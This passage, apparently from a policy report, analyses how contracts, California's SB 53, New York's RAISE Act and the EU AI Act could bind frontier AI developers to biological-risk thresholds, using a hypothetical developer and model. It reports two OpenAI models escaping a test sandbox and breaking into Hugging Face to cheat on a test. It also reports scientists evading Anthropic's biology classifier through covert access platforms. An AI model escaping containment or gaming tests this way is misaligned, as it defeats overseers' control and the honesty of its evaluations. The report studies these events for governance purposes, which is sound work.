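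CAISI would also struggle to impose delays even if it had the power to. It has an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By November the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and still had no permanent leader.

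### Findings that rest on secrets

A government tester may know from classified intelligence what attackers are attempting and where they get stuck, while the developer knows how it trained the model and how often its safeguards fail. A good finding about biological risk needs both, but publishing either could help an attacker or a competitor. Classified testing lets them combine what they know, but the public then has to trust the conclusion without seeing the evidence.

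Recently the American public has not seen the conclusions either. ABC News reports that CAISI stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking why in August 2026. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the center more money and influence. Outsiders cannot check which is happening while the reports stay private. The White House has also not published its own framework for testing models, which it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

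Secrecy makes it more important to separate the people who write the standard from those who apply it. Executive Order 14409, which deals with cyber capability, gives both jobs to the director of the National Security Agency. Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that this leaves nobody outside with the expertise to catch mistakes. Liu would bring in federally funded research centers as assessors, which have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. The agencies would still make the final decision. The same arrangement could work for biology if the assessors included biologists with the right security clearances, but it would take extra time, which a developer close to launch will resent.

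Secret evidence can also make a contract hard to enforce. If Halyard promises to restrict Tern once the model crosses a threshold, a judge may have to decide whether it has done so, perhaps without seeing the classified part of the evidence. Building contracts offer a way around this. They often make a payment depend on an engineer's certificate, and a court enforcing the payment can usually rely on the certificate without inspecting the building. Halyard's contract could likewise make its duty depend on a short signed finding from an assessor with security clearance. The judge would need to see only the signature and the conclusion, unless someone alleged fraud or an obvious mistake. This makes the promise enforceable, but much then depends on the choice of assessor.

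### What users agree to

Terms of use are contracts, but the user makes most of the promises. The user agrees not to misuse the model, and the developer may close the account of anyone who does. The developer normally has no duty to close it, so a member of the public who thinks Anthropic should have banned someone has no contract to sue on.

A developer's threshold finding can nonetheless create obligations for users. Once a developer treats a model as dangerous in biology, it may require scientists, including honest ones, to prove who they are and accept monitoring before they can use the model's full abilities.

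Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) shows how a company enforces its terms. It describes five cases in which biologists used Claude for research that could also support weapons development. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and it stressed that the biologists were working scientists and that it was not accusing them of intending harm.

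| Case | Research | What Claude contributed | What the biological classifier did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Making a virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Later, editing of research papers and code for the platform the scientists used | Blocked the original grant application |
| 2 | How an animal virus adapts to mammals | Weeks of help with planning, data analysis and writing | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models |
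| 3 | How a family of viruses evades immunity | A complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| 4 | Venom molecules as possible medicines | A catalogue of molecules and software for designing new ones | Largely let it through |
| 5 | Computer redesign of toxins | Design work and progress reports | Largely let it through |

Anthropic's fullest explanation of what triggered a review concerns the first case. In May 2026 its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work at a military research institute. Anthropic chose to investigate further because the combination of the blocked request and the military setting worried it. It found that the request came from a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer its services.

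Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to shut down the networks behind them. The operator was back within days. The platform also began using other companies' more permissive models for biology requests that Claude would refuse. Halyard had the same problem with its rival Petrel.

In the second case, an earlier threshold finding affected how much help a researcher could get from AI models. The researcher did much of the work with Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had left under ASL-2 safeguards in 2025. Anthropic estimates that Sonnet 4 and another weak model gave mainly clerical help, much less than a stronger model would have given. This is the company's own estimate, but it fits the policy of putting the strictest safeguards on the most capable models.

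The third case shows how much a threshold finding can leave uncovered. The customer used Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had already treated as crossing CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons. The resulting safeguards did not stop the work because the customer's stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. In the last two cases, Anthropic let the work through by design. It had built the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, and these were experts working on new molecules.

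In those last two cases, Anthropic says the contractual ground for the bans was that the users had broken its rules on which regions it serves, which is unrelated to biology. A rule about location is convenient to enforce because a company can prove where an account is operating much more easily than what a scientist intends. But it is a poor substitute for a rule about dangerous research, because a scientist in a permitted country could do the same work without breaking it.

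### Whom Anthropic told

Anthropic names recipients of its findings in only the first of the five cases, where it told the affected AI companies and government authorities. It also says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". It cites no law that required it to report any of the cases, and describes publishing them as a responsibility. To its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence that its platform might be helping someone develop biological weapons.

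A duty to report would need careful limits. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of which were ordinary civilian science. If every such project had to be reported, the agency receiving the reports would spend most of its time reviewing harmless research. But a duty that covered only people who openly stated a harmful aim would probably miss the more capable ones, who know to hide it.

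In October, a month after Anthropic published the cases, President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times. A scientist using a model to write a grant application may not count as such an incident. California and the European Union have their own incident-reporting laws. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) found increasing calls for the US government to review new models itself and set safety standards, instead of continuing to rely on voluntary consultations.

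### The case for vetted access

Anthropic concluded from the last two cases that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through trusted user programs. Two scientists can ask the same question for opposite reasons, and a classifier given only the question can't tell them apart. Information about the person, their institution and their earlier requests might reveal the difference. This approach also requires the company to keep some record of what users do.

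The argument against relying on a classifier alone is convincing, but the cases also show how hard vetting will be. These were working scientists, and at least two belonged to state-supported research programs. All five could have passed a check that only confirmed they were real biologists. To exclude them on grounds other than location, Anthropic would have to judge their institutions, and it would inevitably turn away some honest researchers at those it distrusts. A government with intelligence about foreign laboratories is better able to make that judgement than a company, though it may be unable to tell rejected scientists its reasons.

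Developers also have to keep vetting users after granting them access, because a scientist's project can change or someone else can take over the account. A sensible access contract would tie permission to a named person and project, require the user to report changes, and let the developer suspend access while it investigates. Research institutions could sign as well, so that a university faces consequences if its staff break the terms.

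### Buyers, cloud services and insurers

A large customer can ask for more than an ordinary user. A government department that buys access to a model could require the supplier to submit new versions for testing, disclose any finding that a model has reached a capability threshold, and add safeguards within a fixed time. Governments seem well placed to do this because they both test models and buy them.

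Britain has deliberately kept testing access separate from government purchasing. DSIT discusses a possible version of Gemini for government departments in the same memorandum that gives UK AISI its access, but the memorandum provides that taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" Google when it competes for contracts. There is a good reason for this: a company should not be able to win public business by doing the government a favour. However, it also means that Google risks no government sales if it cooperates less than it promised. A testing requirement that applied equally to every bidder would avoid the unfairness and keep the leverage. It would have to cover the public version of the model as well as the one the government buys, or a supplier could comply by giving civil servants a safer product than everyone else.

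Cloud companies and other intermediaries may stand between the developer and the user. After Anthropic banned the accounts in its first case, the platform's users still reached Claude through partners that offered zero data retention, so nobody kept the content of the conversations. Many customers want zero retention for legitimate privacy reasons, but a distribution contract could still require a partner to verify its customers and to cut off a banned customer within, say, 24 hours. For models over a biological threshold, it could also require the partner to keep the small share of conversations that a classifier flags. The developer could then enforce these terms against a partner with a business to lose, which is easier than chasing users who can open new accounts.

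An insurer could make its cover depend on the developer following its own safety framework, or charge more after a threshold finding. A higher premium alone would probably not change the developer's behaviour much. Suppose an insurer would pay Halyard up to $500 million for a serious accident, and puts the chance of one at 0.1% a year with strong safeguards and 0.5% without them. Without the safeguards, the insurer's expected annual payout rises from $500,000 to $2.5 million, so Halyard's premium might rise by $2 million a year. Halyard could easily earn that back by launching a few days early. The policy limit weakens the incentive further, because the insurer pays no more than $500 million even if the damage reaches $1 trillion. Insurance would have more force if Halyard could not operate without it, for instance because its lenders or biggest customers required it, and the insurer refused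 cover until Halyard acted on the finding.

### What a binding clause would need

None of the British or American testing agreements, as the governments have described them, makes a test result trigger a duty. A contract that did so would need a named test, someone to decide what the result means, a deadline, a remedy and someone entitled to sue. Halyard and a government testing institute might agree on this:

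> Halyard will give the assessor full access to each new model. Within 60 days, the assessor will certify whether the agreed laboratory trial has ruled out an uplift of 15 percentage points or more. Unless the assessor certifies that it has, Halyard will not release the model without the safeguards listed in this contract. The institute, or the public-health charity named in this contract, may ask a court to enforce this promise.

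Who benefits from a weak trial depends on how the test is worded. Tern's small trial did not rule out 15 points, so Halyard must use the listed safeguards. If the larger trial, with 470 people in each group, also found 8 points, the interval would shrink to about 3 to 13, and Halyard could release Tern without those safeguards. The clause therefore gives Halyard a reason to pay for good evidence.

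Suppose instead that the duty applied only if the trial proved an uplift above 15 points. With 60 people in each group and 15% of the unaided group succeeding, about 46% of the group with Tern would have to succeed before the whole interval lay above 15 points. Halyard would then do best to run the smallest trial the contract allowed.

The clause also has to keep working when the tests change. The assessor should be able to replace a saturated test, but the old one should apply until the new one is ready. Otherwise, a company could escape the duty by retiring the test that triggered it.

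Outside auditors might soon be available as assessors. Six leading companies have agreed to hire them by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). But an auditor whom Halyard can dismiss after an unwelcome finding is not very independent. The contract could let the institute choose the assessor from a list that both sides accept, and prevent Halyard from replacing the assessor before the work is done.

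Sixty days is long by current standards, but a laboratory trial like the one in Boston would take nearly all of it. SecureBio had eighteen days for GPT-6.2 Astra. What happens if time runs out matters as much as how long the assessor has. If Halyard could then launch freely, it would benefit from handing over the model late or giving the assessor poor access. If it had to keep waiting, a slow or hostile assessor could block Tern indefinitely. Under the clause above, Halyard may launch at any time with the listed safeguards, and a delay only stops it from launching without them. This works for monitoring and user vetting but not for downloadable weights, so a contract should make Halyard wait for the certificate before releasing those.

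Damages are a weak remedy if breaking the promise is more profitable than keeping it. Suppose launching without safeguards 45 days early earns Halyard $4 million a day, or $180 million. If the contract sets damages at $100 million and Halyard sees an 80% chance of having to pay, the breach costs it $80 million on average and is still profitable. The damages would have to exceed $225 million to remove the incentive. A court might refuse to enforce a sum that size if it looked like a punishment, because the institute itself would lose little money from an early launch. An injunction, a court order to hold back the model, would address the danger better. It has to come before the release, so the contract should also require Halyard to give the institute a few weeks' notice of any launch.

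The institute can sue because it signed the contract, but it may not want to. Its government might want Halyard's investment, or its policy might change, as American policy on sharing models with Britain did in October. The clause therefore also names a charity. English law lets an outsider enforce a contract term if the contract expressly allows it, and American courts can similarly recognise a beneficiary whom the parties intended to protect. The charity would not need to see classified evidence, because it could rely on the assessor's certificate or the lack of one.

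Halyard would still have to agree to all this. In return, a government could offer to buy from it or share intelligence about threats, and an insurer could offer cover. But a company that refuses to sign takes on none of these duties, and the companies most willing to sign are probably those that would have added the safeguards anyway.

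## California and New York: making companies keep to their own frameworks

A statute can bind companies that would never sign Halyard's contract. California and New York have each passed one for the most advanced AI models, and both legislatures left it to each large developer to decide how much biological capability is too much. The developer sets its thresholds in a safety framework and publishes it, and the state can fine the developer for not following it.

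California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework.

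### Who and what SB 53 covers

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and any later fine-tuning. A company that trains or starts to train such a model is a frontier developer, and it is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties, and all of the act's civil penalties, apply only to large developers. Specialised biological design tools fall outside the act however capable they are, because a frontier model must have broad training data and a general purpose.

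The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
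- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The legislature did not define "expert-level assistance". Thresholds such as Anthropic's CB-1 concern how much a model helps someone with basic training. A model can give expert-quality answers and still help novices very little in a laboratory, so the same evidence might meet the statute's wording but not a company's threshold.

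One exclusion handles the problem of moving baselines fairly well. A risk does not count if it comes from information that people can already find in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Halyard could therefore defend Tern by citing a textbook, but not by showing that Petrel's chatbot gives the same answer.

### What developers must publish and report

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten topics. These include how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies as a result, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights. The duty to comply makes the company's voluntary promises legally binding, but the act does not set their content.

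A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report, which can be a system card, must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps the company took under its framework. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models.

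Incident reports have tighter deadlines. A frontier developer must tell the Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most kinds of incident count only if they cause actual harm. For example, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model must result in death or bodily injury. Deception by a model can count without causing harm if the model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

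These definitions leave a large gap for biology. If thieves took Tern's weights, or a user got past its safeguards and the police arrested that person before anyone was hurt, Halyard would apparently have no incident to report, even though a government would want to know about such a near miss.

The act also protects whistleblowers, but only those whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the act or creating a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

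Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility for whistleblower protection. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, those amendments removed contractors from the protection and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Existing labour law still gives other employees some protection.

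### A biological finding under SB 53

Suppose Halyard had revenue of $2 billion last year and used 3 × 10^26 operations to train Tern. In its published framework, Halyard promises stronger safeguards unless a trial rules out an uplift of 15 percentage points. The trial's range was about −6 to +22 points, which includes 15, so Halyard makes a precautionary finding.

Halyard does not have to tell the state when it makes the finding. Nobody has been hurt, so the finding is not a critical safety incident. The quarterly summaries cover risks from Halyard's own use of Tern, so a finding about what outside users could do with the model might not appear in them. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required developers to disclose that a model had exceeded a threshold, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the legislature dropped that requirement.

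The finding obliges Halyard to add the stronger safeguards, but only because its own framework promises them. The act doesn't otherwise restrict what Halyard does with Tern.

The public learns about the finding when Halyard releases Tern and publishes the transparency report. Halyard may redact details to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, and biological test results could clearly qualify. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. If Halyard never releases Tern, it doesn't have to publish a transparency report.

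If Halyard ignores its framework and launches without the safeguards, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. In the earlier contract example, launching 45 days early earned Halyard $180 million, so a single maximum fine would equal six hours of that income. The act doesn't specify how to count violations. Even if a court counted each day separately, the total would be $45 million, a quarter of the gain. SB 53 doesn't itself provide for a court order to stop the launch, but it leaves other laws intact, so the Attorney General might be able to get one under California's general law on unfair business practices.

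Halyard could also weaken the framework. If it raised its threshold from 15 points to 25, Tern's trial would rule out an effect that large, because the range ends at 22. Halyard would have to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but no official would have to approve the change or the justification. The wording seems to let Halyard change the framework, launch Tern and publish the change a few weeks later. The Attorney General could reasonably argue that the published version binds Halyard until Halyard publishes another, and a court would have to settle the point.

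Failure to make the finding at all is the hardest to punish. If the framework promises a trial before every launch and Halyard skips it, the breach is clear. But if it promises only "appropriate testing", Halyard can run a few benchmarks and stop. Even if Halyard runs the full trial, Tern's wide range proves a breach only if the framework puts the burden of proof on Halyard. Halyard also must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

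### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced much of the text with language from California's law. The original bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, while the final version uses California's tests of computing power and revenue.

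The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also uses SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. It differs from SB 53 mainly in supervision and enforcement.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework | Describes the developer's approach to ten topics | Describes "in detail" how the developer handles the same topics |
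| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Deadline for imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Supervising body | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, paid for by large developers |
| Power to make rules | Can accept equivalent federal incident-reporting rules | Can write rules to implement the act and consider further reporting duties |
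| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who sues for that penalty | The Attorney General only | The Attorney General; the act creates no private right to sue |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who handle safety risks | No section on whistleblowers |

Large developers also need a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and a developer can file it and pay the fee whatever its biological tests show. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

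New York's higher penalties might still not deter Halyard. Even if a court treated each of the 45 days as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $133 million, which is less than Halyard's gain of $180 million.

The new office's power to make rules could matter more than the fines. It may consider additional reporting that would help safety and transparency, so it could perhaps require developers to report biological threshold findings confidentially within a few days. That would restore the disclosure duty that California dropped. The office could also explain in its rules what "in detail" means, and an obvious first step would be to address frameworks that never specify what evidence triggers a safeguard.

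Other states have taken up the same design. Illinois has also enacted a law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as signs of a consensus around published safety frameworks.

### The first complaints and investigations

By early December 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had announced no lawsuit or penalty under SB 53. The public disputes so far concern cyber capability and loss of control, but the disputed wording also appears in companies' promises about biological risk.

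The first allegation of a violation came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had classified the model as High for cyber capability, and its framework required safeguards at that level against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had applied these safeguards, but OpenAI disputes that it broke the law.

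OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Based on its tests and the judgment of internal experts, it had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI had given this reading of the framework in the safety report it published with the model, and it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode answered that the documents did not look ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

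OpenAI's interpretation may well be what its staff intended. But if a company can publish its interpretation of an unclear promise on the day it launches the model, the promise will rarely stop a launch. Words like "meaningful" and "significant" in biological thresholds are at least as open to interpretation.

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a secure testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on a test. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not consider the incident serious enough to require a report under SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thought Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's stronger earlier bill.

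Attorneys general investigated anyway. Steve Marshall of Alabama issued a subpoena on 24 August over what the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) called a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". OpenAI told CNN, in a report carried by KION, that it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and would give the authorities a technical report and publish its findings. Bonta also opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

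Bonta may have a firmer basis than SB 53. OpenAI signed a binding agreement when he cleared its corporate restructuring in 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. The agreement includes security commitments, such as having an internal committee review each model's safety. OpenAI can rewrite its framework alone, but presumably not this agreement, because the state is a party to it.

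LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups sued five leading AI companies on 12 November to halt further development. Members of the public cannot sue for SB 53's penalties, so the coalition had to rely on other law. The case could eventually produce a much stronger remedy than a $1 million fine, but the groups will have to persuade a court to grant it without a statute that specifies when development must stop.

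### Flexible rules and vague promises

The best argument for letting companies write their own thresholds is that nobody knows enough to write good ones into a statute. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes a dilemma in which acting early may entrench bad rules and acting late may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease it by producing evidence. Companies design their own precautions and disclose how they work, and government bodies check their claims. (One of the report's writers now works for Anthropic, and another for California's Office of Emergency Services.)

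The history of biological testing supports this argument. If a legislature had made the Virology Capabilities Test the trigger for regulation in early 2025, its law would now cover practically every new frontier model, whether or not the model was dangerous. Under SB 53, a company can replace a test that no longer distinguishes between models by updating its framework, without waiting for a new law.

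The approach also binds companies quickly. SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it, which would have been difficult if California had first needed to develop its own biological threshold. The major developers already had frameworks to publish, and the law added a duty to follow them.

But if companies choose their own promises and the state punishes only broken ones, precise promises carry more legal risk than vague ones. Suppose Halyard promises stronger safeguards unless a trial rules out 15 points of uplift, while Petrel promises them if its experts conclude that a model gives "significant" help. Both get Tern's results, which don't rule out 15 points, and both launch with ordinary safeguards. Halyard has broken the law, but Petrel probably hasn't, unless someone can show that its experts didn't believe their own conclusion that the help wasn't significant. Halyard therefore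 has a reason to adopt Petrel's wording at its next annual review.

This incentive may be weak because the fines are small, and companies have other reasons to be precise, such as persuading customers and researchers that they take safety seriously. Still, OpenAI's defence in February shows how useful unclear wording can be to a company. Neither state law specifies how much risk may remain after a company has applied its safeguards, so Anterola and colleagues are right only in a limited sense when they describe both laws as requiring companies to mitigate catastrophic risks.

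Verification is the other weak point. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow, but the final act only requires companies to describe their approach to using outside assessors. *Trust but Verify* agrees that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

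A legislature could fix much of this without choosing a biological threshold. It could require each framework to specify what evidence triggers a safeguard, who makes the finding and what happens when a result is inconclusive. It could also require companies to report every threshold finding to the state in confidence, and to keep following the old framework until they publish a new one. Companies would still choose their own thresholds, and some could set them too high, but the Attorney General could at least tell when a company had failed to follow its framework.

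OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but now wants California to go further. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company asked the state to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring for serious incidents while companies train and test models. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warned that the cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but accepted that the safeguards might also be necessary. Extending the duties to training would also help reduce biological risks, since a thief can take a dangerous model before its release. Bonta and a state senator have since introduced a bill for stronger guardrails and "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

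### Attempts in Washington to override state laws

Congress can override state AI laws, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. The Trump administration has tried to achieve much the same without a statute. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, directed the US Attorney General to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off some federal broadband money from any state whose AI rules are "onerous". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that the order sought a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant" state ones.

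Federal agencies have also tried to override state AI laws. The Federal Communications Commission began asking in September 2025 whether its powers could displace them, and Bonta joined 23 other attorneys general in opposing this, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has this power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

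No court had settled that argument by the end of November 2026. Lawsuits over Colorado's law by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI might have tested the argument, but the state replaced the law with a milder one in May, before any court ruled. A lawsuit can therefore weaken state regulation even if the federal government never wins it.

A federal statute would be far more secure. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft House bill. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would have made large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, while barring states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group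 complained the draft did too little about advanced AI's dangers.

The bill they later introduced, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower than the executive actions. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so the bill's effect on them would depend heavily on whether courts read "new" as exempting laws that states had already passed. If courts did not exempt those laws, developers would still have a duty to follow a biological threshold only if the federal law imposed a similar duty.

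On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Congress has passed neither version, though Trahan's should benefit when Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. Under a floor, New York's 72-hour deadline would clearly survive a federal deadline of 15 days. The result would be less clear if the federal law required outside audits but allowed slower incident reports. If courts compared the laws as a whole, one might displace the other entirely. If they compared them provision by provision, Halyard would have to follow the stricter rule on each point.

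## The European Union's AI Act and Code of Practice

The European Union also lets developers choose their own biological thresholds. But its regulator can demand the evidence behind a developer's decision, test the model and require the developer to withdraw it. These powers come from the AI Act, a 2024 law that covers any company offering a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. A Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign, explains in detail how to comply.

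### How a model comes under the rules

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Systemic risk comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities and could foreseeably harm public health, safety or society as a whole. One example in the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, is lowering the barriers to weapons development.

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model falls into this category if suitable tests and benchmarks show that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The 25,000 chips that would need 116 days to reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations would pass the EU threshold in less than 12 days. Halyard's Tern took 3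 × 10^26 operations to train, thirty times the EU threshold.

A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the Act. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the company can contest the presumption of systemic risk but must demonstrate from the model's capabilities that there is none, so the burden of proof is on Halyard.

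The compute threshold may soon cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 within a few years. They urged the Commission to consider raising the threshold or adding measures of capability. The Commission can make either change without a new law, but the Act's text still set the threshold at 10^25 as of 27 July 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a recent set of amendments to the Act, left the articles on classification, investigations and fines unchanged.

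Once a model is in the category, its developer must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks (activeMind.legal's *Article 55* reproduces the wording). The European Commission adds duties to report serious incidents and keep the model secure. None of these duties specifies how much biological uplift is too much. Computing power is enough to bring Tern under the Act. Tern's biological results matter only when Halyard decides what to do about the risk.

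Companies have more time to bring older models into compliance. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that the deadline is 2 August 2027 for models released before 2 August 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, which was released in May 2025.

### Biological risk under the Code

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turned these broad duties into a procedure. Its Safety and Security chapter (reproduced online in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) starts with a safety framework like those in earlier sections. A signatory must confirm its framework at least two weeks before launching a model, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it.

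Halyard would then have to identify the systemic risks from Tern. These would have to include biological risks, because chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks are among those the Code requires every signatory to assess. Halyard would write scenarios of how the harm might happen, run state-of-the-art evaluations and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The Code lists human uplift studies, such as the Boston trial, as one possible kind of evaluation but doesn't require them. The final estimate can be a probability or just a word such as "moderate".

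The company must then set risk tiers for biology, the Code's term for capability thresholds. For some other risks, it can use different criteria. The tiers must be measurable, be defined by what the model can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI and Anthropic already have a second, higher biological threshold. Google DeepMind has only one, so it would need to add another if a Gemini model reached it. It is debatable whether "significant" or "meaningful" help counts as measurable.

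Halyard must also add a safety margin when it compares Tern with its tiers, to allow for weaknesses in the tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that might fail. Tern's measured uplift was 8 percentage points, with a range of about −6 to +22, and Halyard's threshold is 15. With a margin of 5 points, Tern would count as 13 and stay under the threshold, but if Halyard used the top of the range, Tern would count as 22 and cross it. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", though 5 points would be hard to defend when the trial's margin of error was about 14.

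### What follows from an unacceptable risk

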